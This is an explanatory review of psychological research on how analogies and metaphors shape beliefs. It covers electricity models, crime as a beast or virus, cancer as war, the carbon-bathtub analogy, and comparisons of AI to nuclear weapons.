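# How Simplified Pictures and Metaphors Shape Beliefs about AI Risk

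## Pictures, analogies and the beliefs they produce

People who have never studied artificial intelligence (AI) usually learn about its risks in simplified form, such as a politician's comparison of AI to the atomic bomb, a cartoon of AI as a monster in a mask, or a newspaper chart with a steeply rising line. Psychologists and political scientists have long studied how such simplifications affect people. Most of their experiments concern other subjects, such as electricity, crime, climate change and epidemics, though some recent ones deal with AI directly. The practical aim is to distinguish simplifications that teach people something about a danger from those that make them more confident in false beliefs.

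The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons can do either. In May 2023 leading AI scientists and the heads of major AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war" (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) judged that the nuclear analogy had prevailed over all the others.

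Someone who hears AI compared to nuclear weapons may rightly conclude that the harm could reach millions of people and that a handful of individuals hold a great deal of power. Gibbons compares the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons with the position of the company heads who decide when to release a new model. But the listener may also suppose that governments own the technology, that inspectors could find it and count it, and that any disaster would begin with a leader's order. These beliefs are roughly true of warheads but mostly false of AI, which is software developed mostly by private companies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons from the nuclear case and found that these differences came up repeatedly. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) put the number of firms and countries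 developing AI in the tens. The harm Gibbons has in mind would come after a model's release, from strangers using it for their own ends.

An inference from an analogy is false when its conclusion holds for the familiar thing but not for the new one. The analogy alone doesn't show which inferences are false. Recognizing them requires some knowledge of AI, which the people who most need the analogy don't have.

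### How an analogy works

The standard psychological account of analogy is Dedre Gentner's structure mapping, which *Analogical Reasoning* (Gentner and Smith, 2012) summarizes. Every analogy uses a familiar thing, the source, to explain another, the target. The mapping specifies which part of the source stands for which part of the target. Once people have matched the two, they notice relations in the source that are missing from their idea of the target, and they infer that the target has them too. For instance, someone who pictures atmospheric carbon dioxide as water in a bathtub can work out that the level will fall only when more drains away than flows in.

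When people reason by analogy, they transfer the relations between objects but not the properties of single objects. *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds* (Gentner and Gentner, 1983) works through the textbook example, the atom as a small solar system. The sun maps onto the nucleus and the planets onto the electrons, so people infer that electrons go round the nucleus as planets go round the sun. They do not infer that the nucleus is yellow. In symbols, if a relation R(b₁, b₂) holds between two objects in the source, and those objects map onto t₁ and t₂, then people infer that R(t₁, t₂) holds in the target.

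Some relations don't carry over either. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over to the atom, because mass is part of a connected system of causes that includes attraction and orbits, and heat is not. Gentner calls this preference for connected systems systematicity. If she is right, the false inferences to worry about in a picture of AI risk are usually those that belong to the same causal story as the true ones. For example, people who compare AI to the nuclear bomb are unlikely to conclude that AI is radioactive. They may, however, assume that state ownership, secrecy and arms inspections all apply to AI, even if only some do, because all three belong to the story of the bomb.

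Gentner and Smith report that people generally reject or revise an analogy when it leads to a conclusion they know is false. But when the conclusion is a prediction about the future, there may be no facts to check it against.

Gentner and Gentner tested whether people reason with analogies, such as electricity that "flows," or only repeat the words while reasoning some other way. If people do reason with analogies, those who hold different ones should make different mistakes. The researchers compared two common pictures of an electric circuit, one of water in pipes and one of a crowd moving through corridors.

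| In the circuit | Flowing water | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Wire | Pipe | Wide corridor |
| Battery | Pump or reservoir | Loudspeaker urging the crowd on |
| Resistor (a part that hinders the current) | Narrow stretch of pipe | Gate in a barrier |
| Voltage | Water pressure | How hard the crowd pushes |
| Current | Rate of flow | Number passing each second |

The test problems added a second battery or a second resistor to a simple circuit, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side). Series circuits are easy, since a second battery increases the current and a second resistor reduces it. Beginners often get parallel circuits wrong. A second battery in parallel leaves the current unchanged, and a second resistor in parallel increases it.

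The water picture ought to help with batteries. Stacking one reservoir on top of another doubles the pressure, while placing them side by side leaves the water at the same height and so the pressure unchanged. The water picture tends to mislead people about resistors, because two narrow pipes look like two obstacles. The crowd picture has no obvious equivalent for a pair of batteries, but it makes resistors easier to understand, because two gates side by side let twice as many people through. One student, reasoning with water, wrongly predicted less current through parallel resistors, but quickly got the right answer when the experimenter suggested thinking of a crowd.

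In the first experiment, 36 students solved the problems and then reported what they had pictured. Seven had pictured water throughout and eight had pictured a crowd. The water students did better on batteries than on resistors, while the crowd students did better on resistors. This matched the prediction, but the evidence comes from fifteen people who had chosen their own pictures and may have differed in other ways.

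The second experiment addressed that weakness by teaching students the pictures. Eighteen students each read about one of three models: water driven by a pump, water driven by a reservoir, or a crowd of mice on a race course. As expected, the mouse model helped with parallel resistors. Students who had learned it said in 93% of their answers that two such resistors pass at least as much current as one, compared with 63% for the two water groups combined. On a separate task, where only "more current" counted as correct, the mouse group also did better, but with so few students the difference could have been due to chance.

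The prediction failed for batteries. The reservoir group did no better than the others, and on one task the mice group beat both water groups. Gentner and Gentner found the reason when they asked the students about water. The reservoir group answered only 35% of those questions correctly. In later interviews, even college-educated people said that water starts out strong and weakens along the pipe, and they described electric current the same way. They had carried their mistake about water over to electricity. The teaching was also only a page long, so some students may never have taken up the model at all. A sound analogy can still fail when the audience misunderstands its source. Many people who hear AI compared to nuclear weapons may not know how anyone controls nuclear weapons.

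The students were building a mental model, a working idea of how something functions that a person uses to predict what it will do. Collins and Gentner, in *How people construct mental models* (1987), describe people "running" such a model in the mind, as when they imagine spilled milk spreading over a table and dripping off the edge. They also found that people rarely rely on a single analogy. When reasoning about evaporation, a person may picture molecules as popcorn jumping from a pan to explain how they leave the water, and as people in a crowded room to explain how much the air can hold. Some people combine their analogies into a consistent model, while others keep a mix of analogies that contradict each other. People presumably add a new picture of AI to a similar mix, which already includes film robots and the autocomplete on their phones.

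People also don't always use a picture they have seen. Gentner and Smith recount a 1980 study by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak in which about 10% of people solved a hard puzzle unaided. About 30% solved it after reading a story with a parallel solution, and around 90% did when the experimenters also hinted that the story might help.

### The stock of AI metaphors

People compare AI to an unusually large number of things. In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), published by the Institute for Law & AI, Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons and sorted them into five groups. They describe AI's essence (a brain, a black box, an alien), its operation (critics call a language model "autocomplete on steroids"), people's relation to it (a tool, an animal, a child of humanity), its function (an adviser, a weapon, the new electricity), and its impact (a pollutant, a driver of catastrophe).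 Maas also noted what each comparison emphasises to policymakers. Those who think of AI as a product will turn to product-safety rules, which may miss dangers that arise before anything goes on sale. Those who think of it as a nuclear weapon will focus on races between states and on proliferation.

According to Maas, metaphors matter at every stage, from what engineers choose to build to how judges rule. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the models collage tools that store compressed copies of artists' work, which suggests infringement. Their opponents compared the models to an art inspector who takes every possible measurement of a picture but keeps no copy, which suggests fair use. Examples like this are good evidence that people fight over metaphors because they expect them to matter. They are weaker evidence of how much a metaphor changes what anyone believes,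 because Maas's notes on what each metaphor emphasises are one scholar's reading of the debate, and measuring the change requires an experiment.

### Understanding, worry and policy support

A picture can change at least three things, which discussions of "effective" communication often fail to distinguish. It can improve a person's understanding, so that their mental model gives better predictions. It can change their risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious they think a danger is. It can also change their policy support, meaning how much they favour a particular measure, such as a ban or a testing requirement. Psychologists call it a framing effect when presenting the same facts differently changes people's judgements.

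Surveys on AI usually measure worry and policy support with separate questions. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked people to place AI on a seven-point scale from opportunity to risk, and then asked, on another scale, whether AI requires regulation. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), a study of 1,099 Americans, treats perceived risk as one possible predictor of support for slowing AI down or banning some kinds of it, alongside trust in the government, in AI companies and in the technology. Separating the questions makes sense because a person may be alarmed about AI and still oppose a new regulator if they doubt that the government could run one. None of these questions tests whether people understand how AI works.

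Most of the evidence on framing comes from survey experiments, in which researchers randomly assign people to see different material and then ask everyone the same questions. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, politics and everything else, so a difference in their answers larger than chance would produce must come from the material. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments with 10,800 people in all. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about benefits. A control group read no headlines.

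The effect size is how much the groups' answers differ. In the first of these experiments, people who had read the existential headlines rated AI's capability of causing such a catastrophe 0.28 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 5, than the control group did. The same difference would appear if 28 of every 100 people raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread.

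A study should report how easily chance could have produced its effects, especially when it tests many hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the number of tests. The result on the five-point scale replicated (0.25 points), but a similar result on a ten-point scale was not statistically significant after the correction. They also came to suspect that their question about capability mixed up an outcome's likelihood with its severity, and in later rounds they asked about likelihood and impact separately.

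Some researchers also question the same people twice. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), participants gave their views before and after reading a packet about an AI system. One packet consisted of doomsday articles, to check whether a single sitting could change opinions at all.

Climate research shows most clearly that the same message can affect belief, policy support, sharing and action differently. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages and exercises on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Making climate change feel closer in time and place raised belief in it most, by 2.3 points out of a hundred. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation raised policy support most, by 2.6 points. Frightening or upsetting material raised willingness to share information most, by 12.1%,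 but it lowered support for climate policy among people who already doubted climate change. Nothing increased the number of trees that participants earned through a tedious screening task, and several messages reduced it, perhaps because they had used up the time people were willing to give.

Large changes of opinion are just as hard to interpret. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk and discussion. The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe, if AI development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. People also grew more confident, and those whose estimates rose most tended to gain the most confidence. The survey's organisers took this as a sign that the audience was updating its beliefs. They may be right, but a persuasive talk full of errors could produce the same pattern, and nobody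 knows the correct figure to compare the answers with.

A better test is whether a picture informs people, by making them more accurate on questions they will act on, or misleads them, by making them more confident in false inferences. A change in opinion alone shows neither, because someone who learns a true fact about AI may come away calmer or more frightened, and two people who learn the same fact may want opposite laws.

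Maas would object to part of this, on the grounds that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right about metaphors, but the test scores the conclusions people draw from them, and those can be wrong. It scores each question separately, so the same picture may lead to a right answer on one and a wrong answer on another, as the water analogy does with batteries and resistors. The test cannot score an answer about the probability of extinction, but it can score one about whether a company that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can take them back. The company cannot, and a person who thinks of AI as a warhead in a guarded silo may well get that wrong.

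## Crime as a beast and cancer as an enemy

Changing one word in a report on crime can alter what readers want done about it, though probably by less than the first experiments suggested. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave people a short report on rising crime in Addison, a fictional American city. The report called crime a beast for some readers and a virus for others. If people reason with such metaphors, as Gentner's students did with water and crowds, they should want to handle crime as they would a real beast or virus.

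The researchers first asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a literal beast or virus. Those who imagined a beast all wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it. Those who imagined a virus wanted to find its source, teach residents how to avoid it and stop it spreading. So readers of the report that called crime a beast should favour police and prisons, while readers of the one that called it a virus should favour social reform.

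In the first experiment, 485 students read one of the two versions, which described crime either as a wild beast "preying on" Addison and "lurking in" every neighbourhood or as a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" its neighbourhoods. The statistics were identical, including a rise in murders from 330 to more than 500 in three years. The students then wrote what Addison should do. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had read, sorted the answers into enforcement (more police, harsher penalties, new jails) and reform (finding root causes, mending the economy, improving schools). Of the students who read about a beast, 74% proposed enforcement, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.

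Four more experiments, each with roughly 170 to 250 people recruited online, narrowed down where the difference came from.

| Experiment | What the researchers did | Chose enforcement after "beast" | Chose enforcement after "virus" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Used the metaphor several times | 74% | 56% |
| 2 | Changed a single word in the first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| 3 | Took the word out of the report and had people give a synonym for it beforehand | 64% | 65% |
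| 4 | Put the word in the first sentence and asked which of four topics to investigate | 40% | 22% |
| 5 | Repeated experiment 4 with the metaphor in the last sentence | 31% | 36% |

The third experiment tested whether the word "beast" simply brings hunting and cages to mind, whatever the topic. If so, thinking of a synonym for "beast" just before reading about crime should also have influenced readers' answers, but it did not. In the fifth, readers met the metaphor immediately before they answered. It made no difference, which was more surprising because the metaphor should have been freshest then. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that an early metaphor changes how people read everything after it. For example, the report mentioned a city whose "defense systems have weakened," a phrase that suits an animal attack or an infection equally well. If they are right, a metaphor has more effect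 in a headline than in a closing line.

Hardly anyone noticed the metaphor's influence. When students in the first experiment were asked which part of the report had swayed them most, only 3% pointed to the metaphor. Most chose the crime figures, which were the same for everybody. By Thibodeau and Boroditsky's count, the metaphor moved support for enforcement by 18 to 22 percentage points in experiments 2 and 4, compared with a gap of only 8 points between Republicans and everyone else.

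### The dispute over the crime experiments

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, doubted that one word could have such a large effect. The original experiments had no version without a metaphor, they noted, so nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had increased support for enforcement or the virus metaphor had reduced it. The report also contained other figurative phrases, such as "in good shape" and "succumbed," that might have influenced readers. And the experimenters had not asked readers for their views beforehand.

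Their four experiments addressed all of this. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem" and versions that replaced the other figurative phrases with plain ones. Instead of writing their own proposals, people ranked five measures, a format that Thibodeau and Boroditsky had used in a later study. These were street patrols, longer prison sentences, education reform, welfare and jobs, and neighbourhood watch programmes with community outreach. In the first two experiments, people ranked them both before and after reading. The first experiment was conducted in Dutch in the Netherlands and replaced Addison with the real city of Almere, while the other three had American participants. The analyses covered 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 people.

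The metaphor had no detectable effect in any of the experiments. In the largest, average support for enforcement, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.05 after "beast," 1.09 after "virus" and 1.10 after "problem." Removing the supporting phrases made no difference either. But reading any version of the report increased support for enforcement. In the two experiments that measured opinion beforehand, it rose from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans.

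Steen and colleagues suggest that reading about crime makes people more punitive. That is plausible, but they also asked a different question after the reading than before it. The first question was about crime in the country's top ten cities, and the second was about one city where crime was rising fast. Some of the shift towards punitive answers may be a sensible response to a different problem.

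Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), arguing first that most of the new experiments were too small. Steen and colleagues had run their fourth experiment for this reason, after calculating that each of the first three had only about a 28% chance of detecting a small effect.

The reply's main argument was about neighbourhood watch, which both teams had counted as enforcement because people in 2011 had rated it at 59 on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement). When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked again in 2014, the average was 37. They took this to mean that opinion had shifted, perhaps because race and policing had been major news in 2013 and 2014. Opinion may have shifted, but the 2011 rating came from only 35 people and was already close to the middle of the scale.

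Moving that one option to the other column reverses the result. Thibodeau and Boroditsky pooled the relevant answers from Steen and colleagues' largest experiment with those from their own new experiment, for a total of 876 people. Under the old scoring, 54% of beast readers and 61% of virus readers chose enforcement, the opposite of the prediction. Under the new scoring, the figures are 34% and 30%, as predicted. But a four-point gap between groups of this size would occur by chance about one time in six. It was statistically significant only in a model that also accounted for age, sex and politics.

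The unscored answers are clearer evidence that the metaphor had an effect. Neighbourhood watch was the first choice of 32% of virus readers and 20% of beast readers, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The two groups did not differ reliably in how often they chose any of the other four measures, including patrols and prison, for which the theory's prediction is plainest.

A second new experiment left out neighbourhood watch and gave 521 people a choice between street patrols and education reform. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of people who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported this as significant because more than half of all answers matched the metaphor. But in a direct comparison of the two groups, chance would produce a difference this large about one time in twelve. When the researchers pooled all three experiments,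 they did find a significant effect, and it was as strong in people who had forgotten the metaphorical word as in those who remembered it.

The two-option experiment did not replicate the 2011 comparison with party politics. In it, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a gap nearly three times as large as the one between the metaphors.

Both sides have a point about the control text. Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked 248 people to rate the opening sentences, and people rated crime as much less severe when it was called a "problem" than when it was called a "beast" (58 against 80 out of 100). They also rated "problem" as a far more conventional way to talk. So "problem" is not a neutral baseline, because it differs from "beast" in more than being literal. But anyone writing about a danger has to choose between a metaphor and ordinary words, so the useful comparison for them is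 between those two, even if the ordinary words aren't neutral.

FORRT's public atlas of replications records that Christmann and Göhring repeated the *Metaphors We Think With* study in German in 2016 and reproduced its main effect. That result is taken from the abstract, and the atlas does not list Steen and colleagues' experiments. Overall, the evidence favours a real effect of a few percentage points, small enough for one ambiguous answer option to hide.

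### How large the effect is on average

Beyond crime, three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, have compared metaphors with literal wording. According to *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support* (Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong, 2022), the meta-analyses show that metaphors persuade, but the effects are small and vary a good deal from study to study.

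One of the three covers 91 experiments on political topics, published between 2000 and 2017, with 34,783 participants. On average, people who read a metaphorical text moved 0.11 standard deviations further in the direction it implied than people who read a non-metaphorical one. In a random pair with one person from each group, the reader of the metaphor would be the more persuaded about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The average effect was larger for beliefs (0.29) than for attitudes such as policy preferences (0.10). For intentions to act, it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

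Those averages combine two kinds of experiment. In 55 of them, the researchers changed metaphorical words, such as by writing that politicians "attack" and "battle" each other. The other 36 used what the meta-analysis calls metaphorical concepts, where the whole account follows a comparison even if few of its words are metaphorical. For example, an election story about who is ahead and what tactics each side is using treats politics as a contest, even if it never says that anyone "fights." The average effect was 0.04 for metaphorical words and 0.22 for metaphorical concepts.

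The larger figure may not be due to metaphor at all. A story about campaign tactics contains different information from a story about the candidates' policies, so it makes sense for readers to draw different conclusions from them. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *The Psychology of Framing* that many framing effects are sensible responses to messages that communicate different things. The figure for words is a better estimate of what happens when only the metaphor changes and the facts stay fixed. An effect that small is easy to miss, which may partly explain why experiments on humanlike language about AI have found so little.

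The true averages could be even lower, since experiments in journals reported larger effects (0.13) than those in dissertations and other outlets (0.05), although that difference was only marginally significant. The meta-analysis excluded the 2011 crime experiments because they had no plain version, but it included the four by Steen and colleagues. Its averages therefore measure how much a metaphor sways people compared with plain text. Two metaphors that sway people in opposite directions could differ from each other by more than that. Every experiment used written or spoken words, so the meta-analysis gives no estimate of the effect of pictures.

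Later experiments have tried to find out when a metaphor works. Ahrens and colleagues had Americans read an opinion piece calling for the United Nations to intervene in a war between two invented countries. Depending on the version, a region might be "trapped" in war (a familiar metaphor), "entangled" in it (a fresher one) or simply "involved." In the first experiment, with 331 people, readers of the fresher metaphors thought the piece was better written and argued, which was associated with a more favourable view of the policy. Two further experiments with a shorter text did not repeat that pattern. Instead, readers found the metaphors novel, liked the text more and so supported the policy more. Because the explanation changed between experiments, it needs another test before anyone relies on it.

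### The war on cancer

The crime experiments can show that a metaphor changes which policies people support, but not whether it informs or misleads them, because nobody knows the right policy for Addison. Cancer allows a stricter test. Some ways to lower the risk of cancer are well established, so a metaphor that turns people away from those methods has misled them.

Public campaigns urge people to "fight" cancer, and newspapers describe patients as "battling" it, presumably to spur people to act. The psychologists David Hauser and Norbert Schwarz suspected that this war metaphor might instead discourage prevention, because much of prevention means not doing things. An expert review had listed eleven recommendations for reducing the risk of cancer. Six were to limit or avoid something, such as alcohol, red meat, salty food or tobacco, and only three were to do more of something, such as exercising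 or eating vegetables.

A person who thinks of cancer as an enemy can easily see treatment as an attack on it, because war has enemies, weapons and attacks. But war has no part that matches restraint, so turning down a second glass of wine does not correspond to anything a fighter does. In a large collection of American English, Hauser and Schwarz found that the odds of "inhibit" appearing near "attack" were a twentieth of the odds of its appearing near "prevent." In the false inferences about the atom and the bomb, people carried over a wrong idea, but here they overlook a right one because nothing in war reminds them of it.

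*The war on prevention* (2014) reported three experiments that supported the idea. People read health messages that differed in only a few words. Some of the messages presented cancer as an enemy. After reading these, people thought less readily of restraint as a way to prevent cancer and were less inclined to practise it. Cancer Today, a magazine that interviewed Hauser, gives avoiding the sun and eating less red meat as examples of such restraint. People were also no more inclined to watch for symptoms, seek treatment, or eat more fruit and vegetables.

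As a remedy, the third experiment also tested a message that described restraint as a way to fight the enemy, which made restraint more appealing. This is the best evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the new description should not have helped if the war metaphor had merely frightened or discouraged people.

Schwarz has since put the idea more broadly. In *Casting cancer as a ‘war’ or ‘battle’ may harm health, study finds*, he told USC Dornsife that people who want to beat bad odds reach for big weapons: "You don't eat salad." This goes further than the experiments, which found that the war metaphor failed to increase people's interest in active measures such as eating vegetables, not that it reduced their interest.

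*The War on Prevention II* (Hauser and Schwarz, 2019) reports a second set of four studies, on beliefs about cancer. Most participants were not cancer patients. In two studies, they read about Susan, a school bus driver whose doctor would either "treat her cancer" or "fight" the cancer that had "invaded" her body. In the other two, they read about Joe, whose experience with cancer was described as either a battle or a journey. They then rated how difficult, gruelling, arduous and exhausting the patient's experience would be.

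In all four studies, people who read about cancer as a battle expected treatment to be harder, by between 0.09 and 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. The difference was statistically significant in only two studies, one of the two about Susan and one of the two about Joe. Pooled, the four studies give an effect of 0.23 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.10 to 0.35. Cancer treatment is often gruelling, so a reader who comes to expect this has not necessarily been misled.

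Fatalism about prevention is more clearly a mistake. In one of the Joe studies, 200 people also rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with ten statements saying, in effect, that anyone who is meant to get cancer will get it whatever they do. Battle readers averaged 2.53 and journey readers 2.24. Both groups leaned towards disagreeing, but the battle readers did so less firmly.

This result rests on a single study. More people had dropped out of the battle group by then (19%, against 11%), and unequal losses can undo the balance that random assignment creates. The study also had no version without a metaphor, so the journey may have made people less fatalistic while the battle had no effect. Steen and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the crime experiments.

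Some predicted effects did not appear. Hauser and Schwarz expected people who read about cancer as a battle to see a doctor sooner about a worrying symptom, because soldiers keep watch. They asked 200 people what they would do if they found a suspicious change in a breast or testicle. By the stricter of two measures, 33% of those who read about a battle and 30% of those who read about a journey said they would put off seeing a doctor, a difference well within chance. The first Susan study also found no effect on readers' views of how much control a patient has over recovery or how much effort she will make, although another team had reported similar effects in 2018. With 196 people, the study could easily have missed a small one.

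Vigilance is as much a part of war as hardship is, yet only hardship seems to have carried over to how people think about cancer. Researchers can use a metaphor's mapping, the list of what corresponds to what, to choose which inferences to test, but they cannot use it to predict which ones people will draw.

The idea that war metaphors leave no room for restraint doesn't explain all of their effects either. According to Hauser and Schwarz, other researchers found that people were more willing to get vaccinated when flu was described as a beast or an army, and more willing to wear sunscreen when the sun was described as hostile. These findings fit the account, since people can use a vaccine or sunscreen to defend themselves against an attacker. Climate change fits it less well. Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, found that people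 who read about a "war" on climate change felt more urgency, saw more risk and were more willing to conserve than people who read about a "race." Readers of a version with neither metaphor generally fell in between.

Conserving largely means using less, which is restraint. One possible explanation is that a war on climate change makes people think of a whole country at war, with rationing and shared sacrifice, while a battle with cancer makes them think of a single fighter. Nobody seems to have tested this. If it is right, knowing that a metaphor involves war is not enough to predict what people will infer from it, and the same caution applies to talk of an AI arms race, which borrows from both war and racing.

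## Carbon dioxide as water in a bathtub

Anyone who knows how much carbon dioxide enters and leaves the air each year can work out whether the level will rise or fall. People's answers to this question are right or wrong, unlike their proposals for fighting crime in Addison, so researchers can test whether an analogy improves them. Without help, many people wrongly assume that if the world merely stopped increasing its emissions, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air would stop increasing too.

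The carbon in the atmosphere is a stock, an amount that builds up over time. Emissions are its inflow, and the carbon that plants and oceans absorb is its outflow. The stock grows whenever the inflow exceeds the outflow, even if both are constant. In *Comparing the atmosphere to a bathtub* (2013), Guy, Kashima and colleagues told participants that human activity adds about 7.8 gigatons (billion tons) of carbon to the air each year and that natural processes remove about 3.1. At those rates, the stock grows by 4.7 gigatons a year, or 47 gigatons in a decade.

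| Yearly emissions (gigatons of carbon) | Yearly absorption | Yearly change in the stock |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8 (held steady) | 3.1 | +4.7 |
| 3.9 (cut by half) | 3.1 | +0.8 |
| 3.1 (cut by 60%) | 3.1 | 0 |
| 2.0 (cut by 74%) | 3.1 | −1.1 |

On these figures, the level of carbon dioxide in the air would keep rising even if emissions were halved. The bathtub analogy is meant to make this obvious by comparing emissions to the tap, absorption to the drain, and the carbon in the air to the water in the tub. If water pours in more than twice as fast as it drains, turning the tap down a little only slows the rise.

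### A mistake that educated people make

In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (2007), John Sterman and Linda Booth Sweeney tested 212 graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students read material from an Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change summary for policymakers, then saw a scenario for the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. In one version, it rose to 400 parts per million and levelled off by 2100. The students had to work out what emissions would produce that result. About 70% kept emissions at their current rate or increased them, but emissions needed to fall until they equalled absorption. Sterman and Booth Sweeney compared this mistake to believing that a bathtub that fills faster than it drains will never overflow.

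Guy and colleagues thought the test was needlessly hard because it used technical language and five graphs, only one of which was needed for the answer. That may explain some of the errors, but people also fail at much simpler problems. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) used a graph of how many people entered and left a department store in each of 30 minutes. To tell when the store was fullest, people have to find when departures overtake arrivals. In earlier studies, only about 42% of people answered such questions correctly. A common mistake was to pick the minute when arrivals exceeded departures by the most, although the store kept filling after that.

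In one version of this error, which researchers call the correlation heuristic, people assume that a stock follows the same path as its inflow, so they expect steady emissions to produce a steady level. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, asked 141 staff and students at an Australian university to choose the right emissions graph out of four and explain their choice. In about 21% of the explanations, people matched patterns in this way, but in 28% they considered both emissions and absorption and still related them wrongly. One person thought the level would stay the same as long as the gap between the two stayed the same. Reminding that person about the drain would not help, because they had already thought of it and instead needed to see that a constant gap means a constant rise.

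### Testing the bathtub

Guy and colleagues first had participants read how a tap and an open drain determine the water level in a bath. Participants then read a story about an industrial accident that had contaminated the local water supply. In the story, the reader runs a bath to flush the pipes, leaves the room, and returns to find toxic water close to the rim. Turning the tap down slows the rise but doesn't stop it, and the water falls only after another, larger turn. Participants next read a passage about carbon in the atmosphere and matched parts of it with parts of the bath story, with water and carbon already paired as an example. This exercise makes people work out the mapping for themselves, which Gentner's theory suggests should help.

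The first study had 100 university students, some of whom received the analogy. All of them then estimated the yearly emissions that would stabilise carbon dioxide by 2030, on a scale from 0 to 10 gigatons. The correct answer was 3.1, the current rate of absorption. For some students, a sentence or two gave the current rates of emission and absorption, while others saw the rates on a line graph. These were the average estimates:

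| | Rates in words | Rates on a graph |
|---|---|---|
| No analogy | 5.34 | 5.18 |
| Bathtub analogy | 3.92 | 6.13 |

When the rates appeared in words, students who had read the analogy gave lower estimates, and the difference was statistically significant. When the rates appeared on a graph, the analogy group gave higher estimates, though that difference could have been due to chance. Across both formats, the analogy had no detectable effect.

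Very few students got the answer exactly right. Among those who had read about the bathtub, 17% gave the correct answer of 3.1 when the rates were in words (four students out of 24, the reported statistics imply), and none did when the rates were on a graph. The average of 3.92 mostly reflects lower guesses by people who still hadn't found the rule, though it looks close to the correct answer. The analogy seems to have taught most of them that emissions must fall a long way, but only a few of them exactly how far.

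The analogy's apparent effect on policy preferences was much larger. The students chose between acting now even at significant cost, taking gradual low-cost steps, and avoiding costly steps until everyone was sure that climate change was a problem. Among those who had read the analogy, 81% chose to act now, compared with 52% of those who had not. If understanding had produced that difference, students who favoured acting now should have given better estimates. But their average was 5.17, almost the same as the 5.10 given by those who favoured gradual steps. Either figure would leave carbon building up by about two gigatons a year.

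Among the students who hadn't read the analogy, support for action also differed between groups whose average estimates were almost identical. Of those who saw the rates in words, 69% wanted to act now, compared with 35% of those who saw the graph. It is hard to say why a graph would halve support, and with about 25 students in each group, the true difference may be much smaller.

### The same test on the Australian public

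The second study repeated the test with 335 members of the Australian public, aged 18 to 86. This time the analogy lowered estimates slightly across the whole sample, from an average of 5.83 to 5.09, after adjustment for age and belief in climate change. The difference was at the usual threshold for statistical significance. The format of the rates made a bigger difference. Estimates averaged 4.86 when the rates were in words and 6.06 when they were on a graph. Among people who had read the analogy, 11% of those given the rates in words answered correctly, and again none of those given the graph did.

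Guy and colleagues recommended that communicators avoid line graphs of emission and absorption rates when explaining accumulation to the public. The advice is sound for this kind of graph and question, since the graph was associated with worse estimates in both studies. Other climate charts may work differently.

The analogy's benefits appeared to depend on education, though the evidence was marginal. People who had finished school but not gone to university showed the same pattern as the students in the first study. With the analogy, their average estimate was 3.88 when the rates were in words and 5.96 when they were on a graph. For university-educated people, only the format, words or graph, made a reliable difference. The 37 people who had not finished school were too few for a clear result, and the text, written at about a ninth-grade reading level, may have been too hard for some of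 them.

The large increase in support for action did not recur.

| Education | Favoured acting now, no analogy | Favoured acting now, with analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Did not finish school | 35% | 12% |
| Finished school only | 37% | 41% |
| University | 55% | 63% |

Only the least educated group showed a difference larger than chance would readily explain, and in that group people given the analogy were less supportive of action. Seven of the 17 who were given it wanted no costly steps until everyone was sure, compared with one of the 17 who were not. A difference of six people is weak evidence of a backlash, especially in a study that made many comparisons, but it suggests that the first study's result might not hold for people outside a university. As before, people who favoured stronger action did not give reliably more accurate estimates.

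The bathtub analogy modestly improved understanding in both studies, provided the rates were not shown on a graph. In both studies, people who understood more did not want more done than others did.

### The air mattress, the balloon and the debt

Other analogies for the same process have had very different results. Guy and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Erling Moxnes and Ali Kerem Saysel, in which people chose emissions for each decade to try to make carbon dioxide settle at a given level. One group worked instead on a children's air mattress, with air flowing in and out. Another group pictured the atmosphere as a balloon that air entered through one hole and left through another. Every group overestimated how much could safely flow in. The mattress group overestimated least, and the balloon group did worst.

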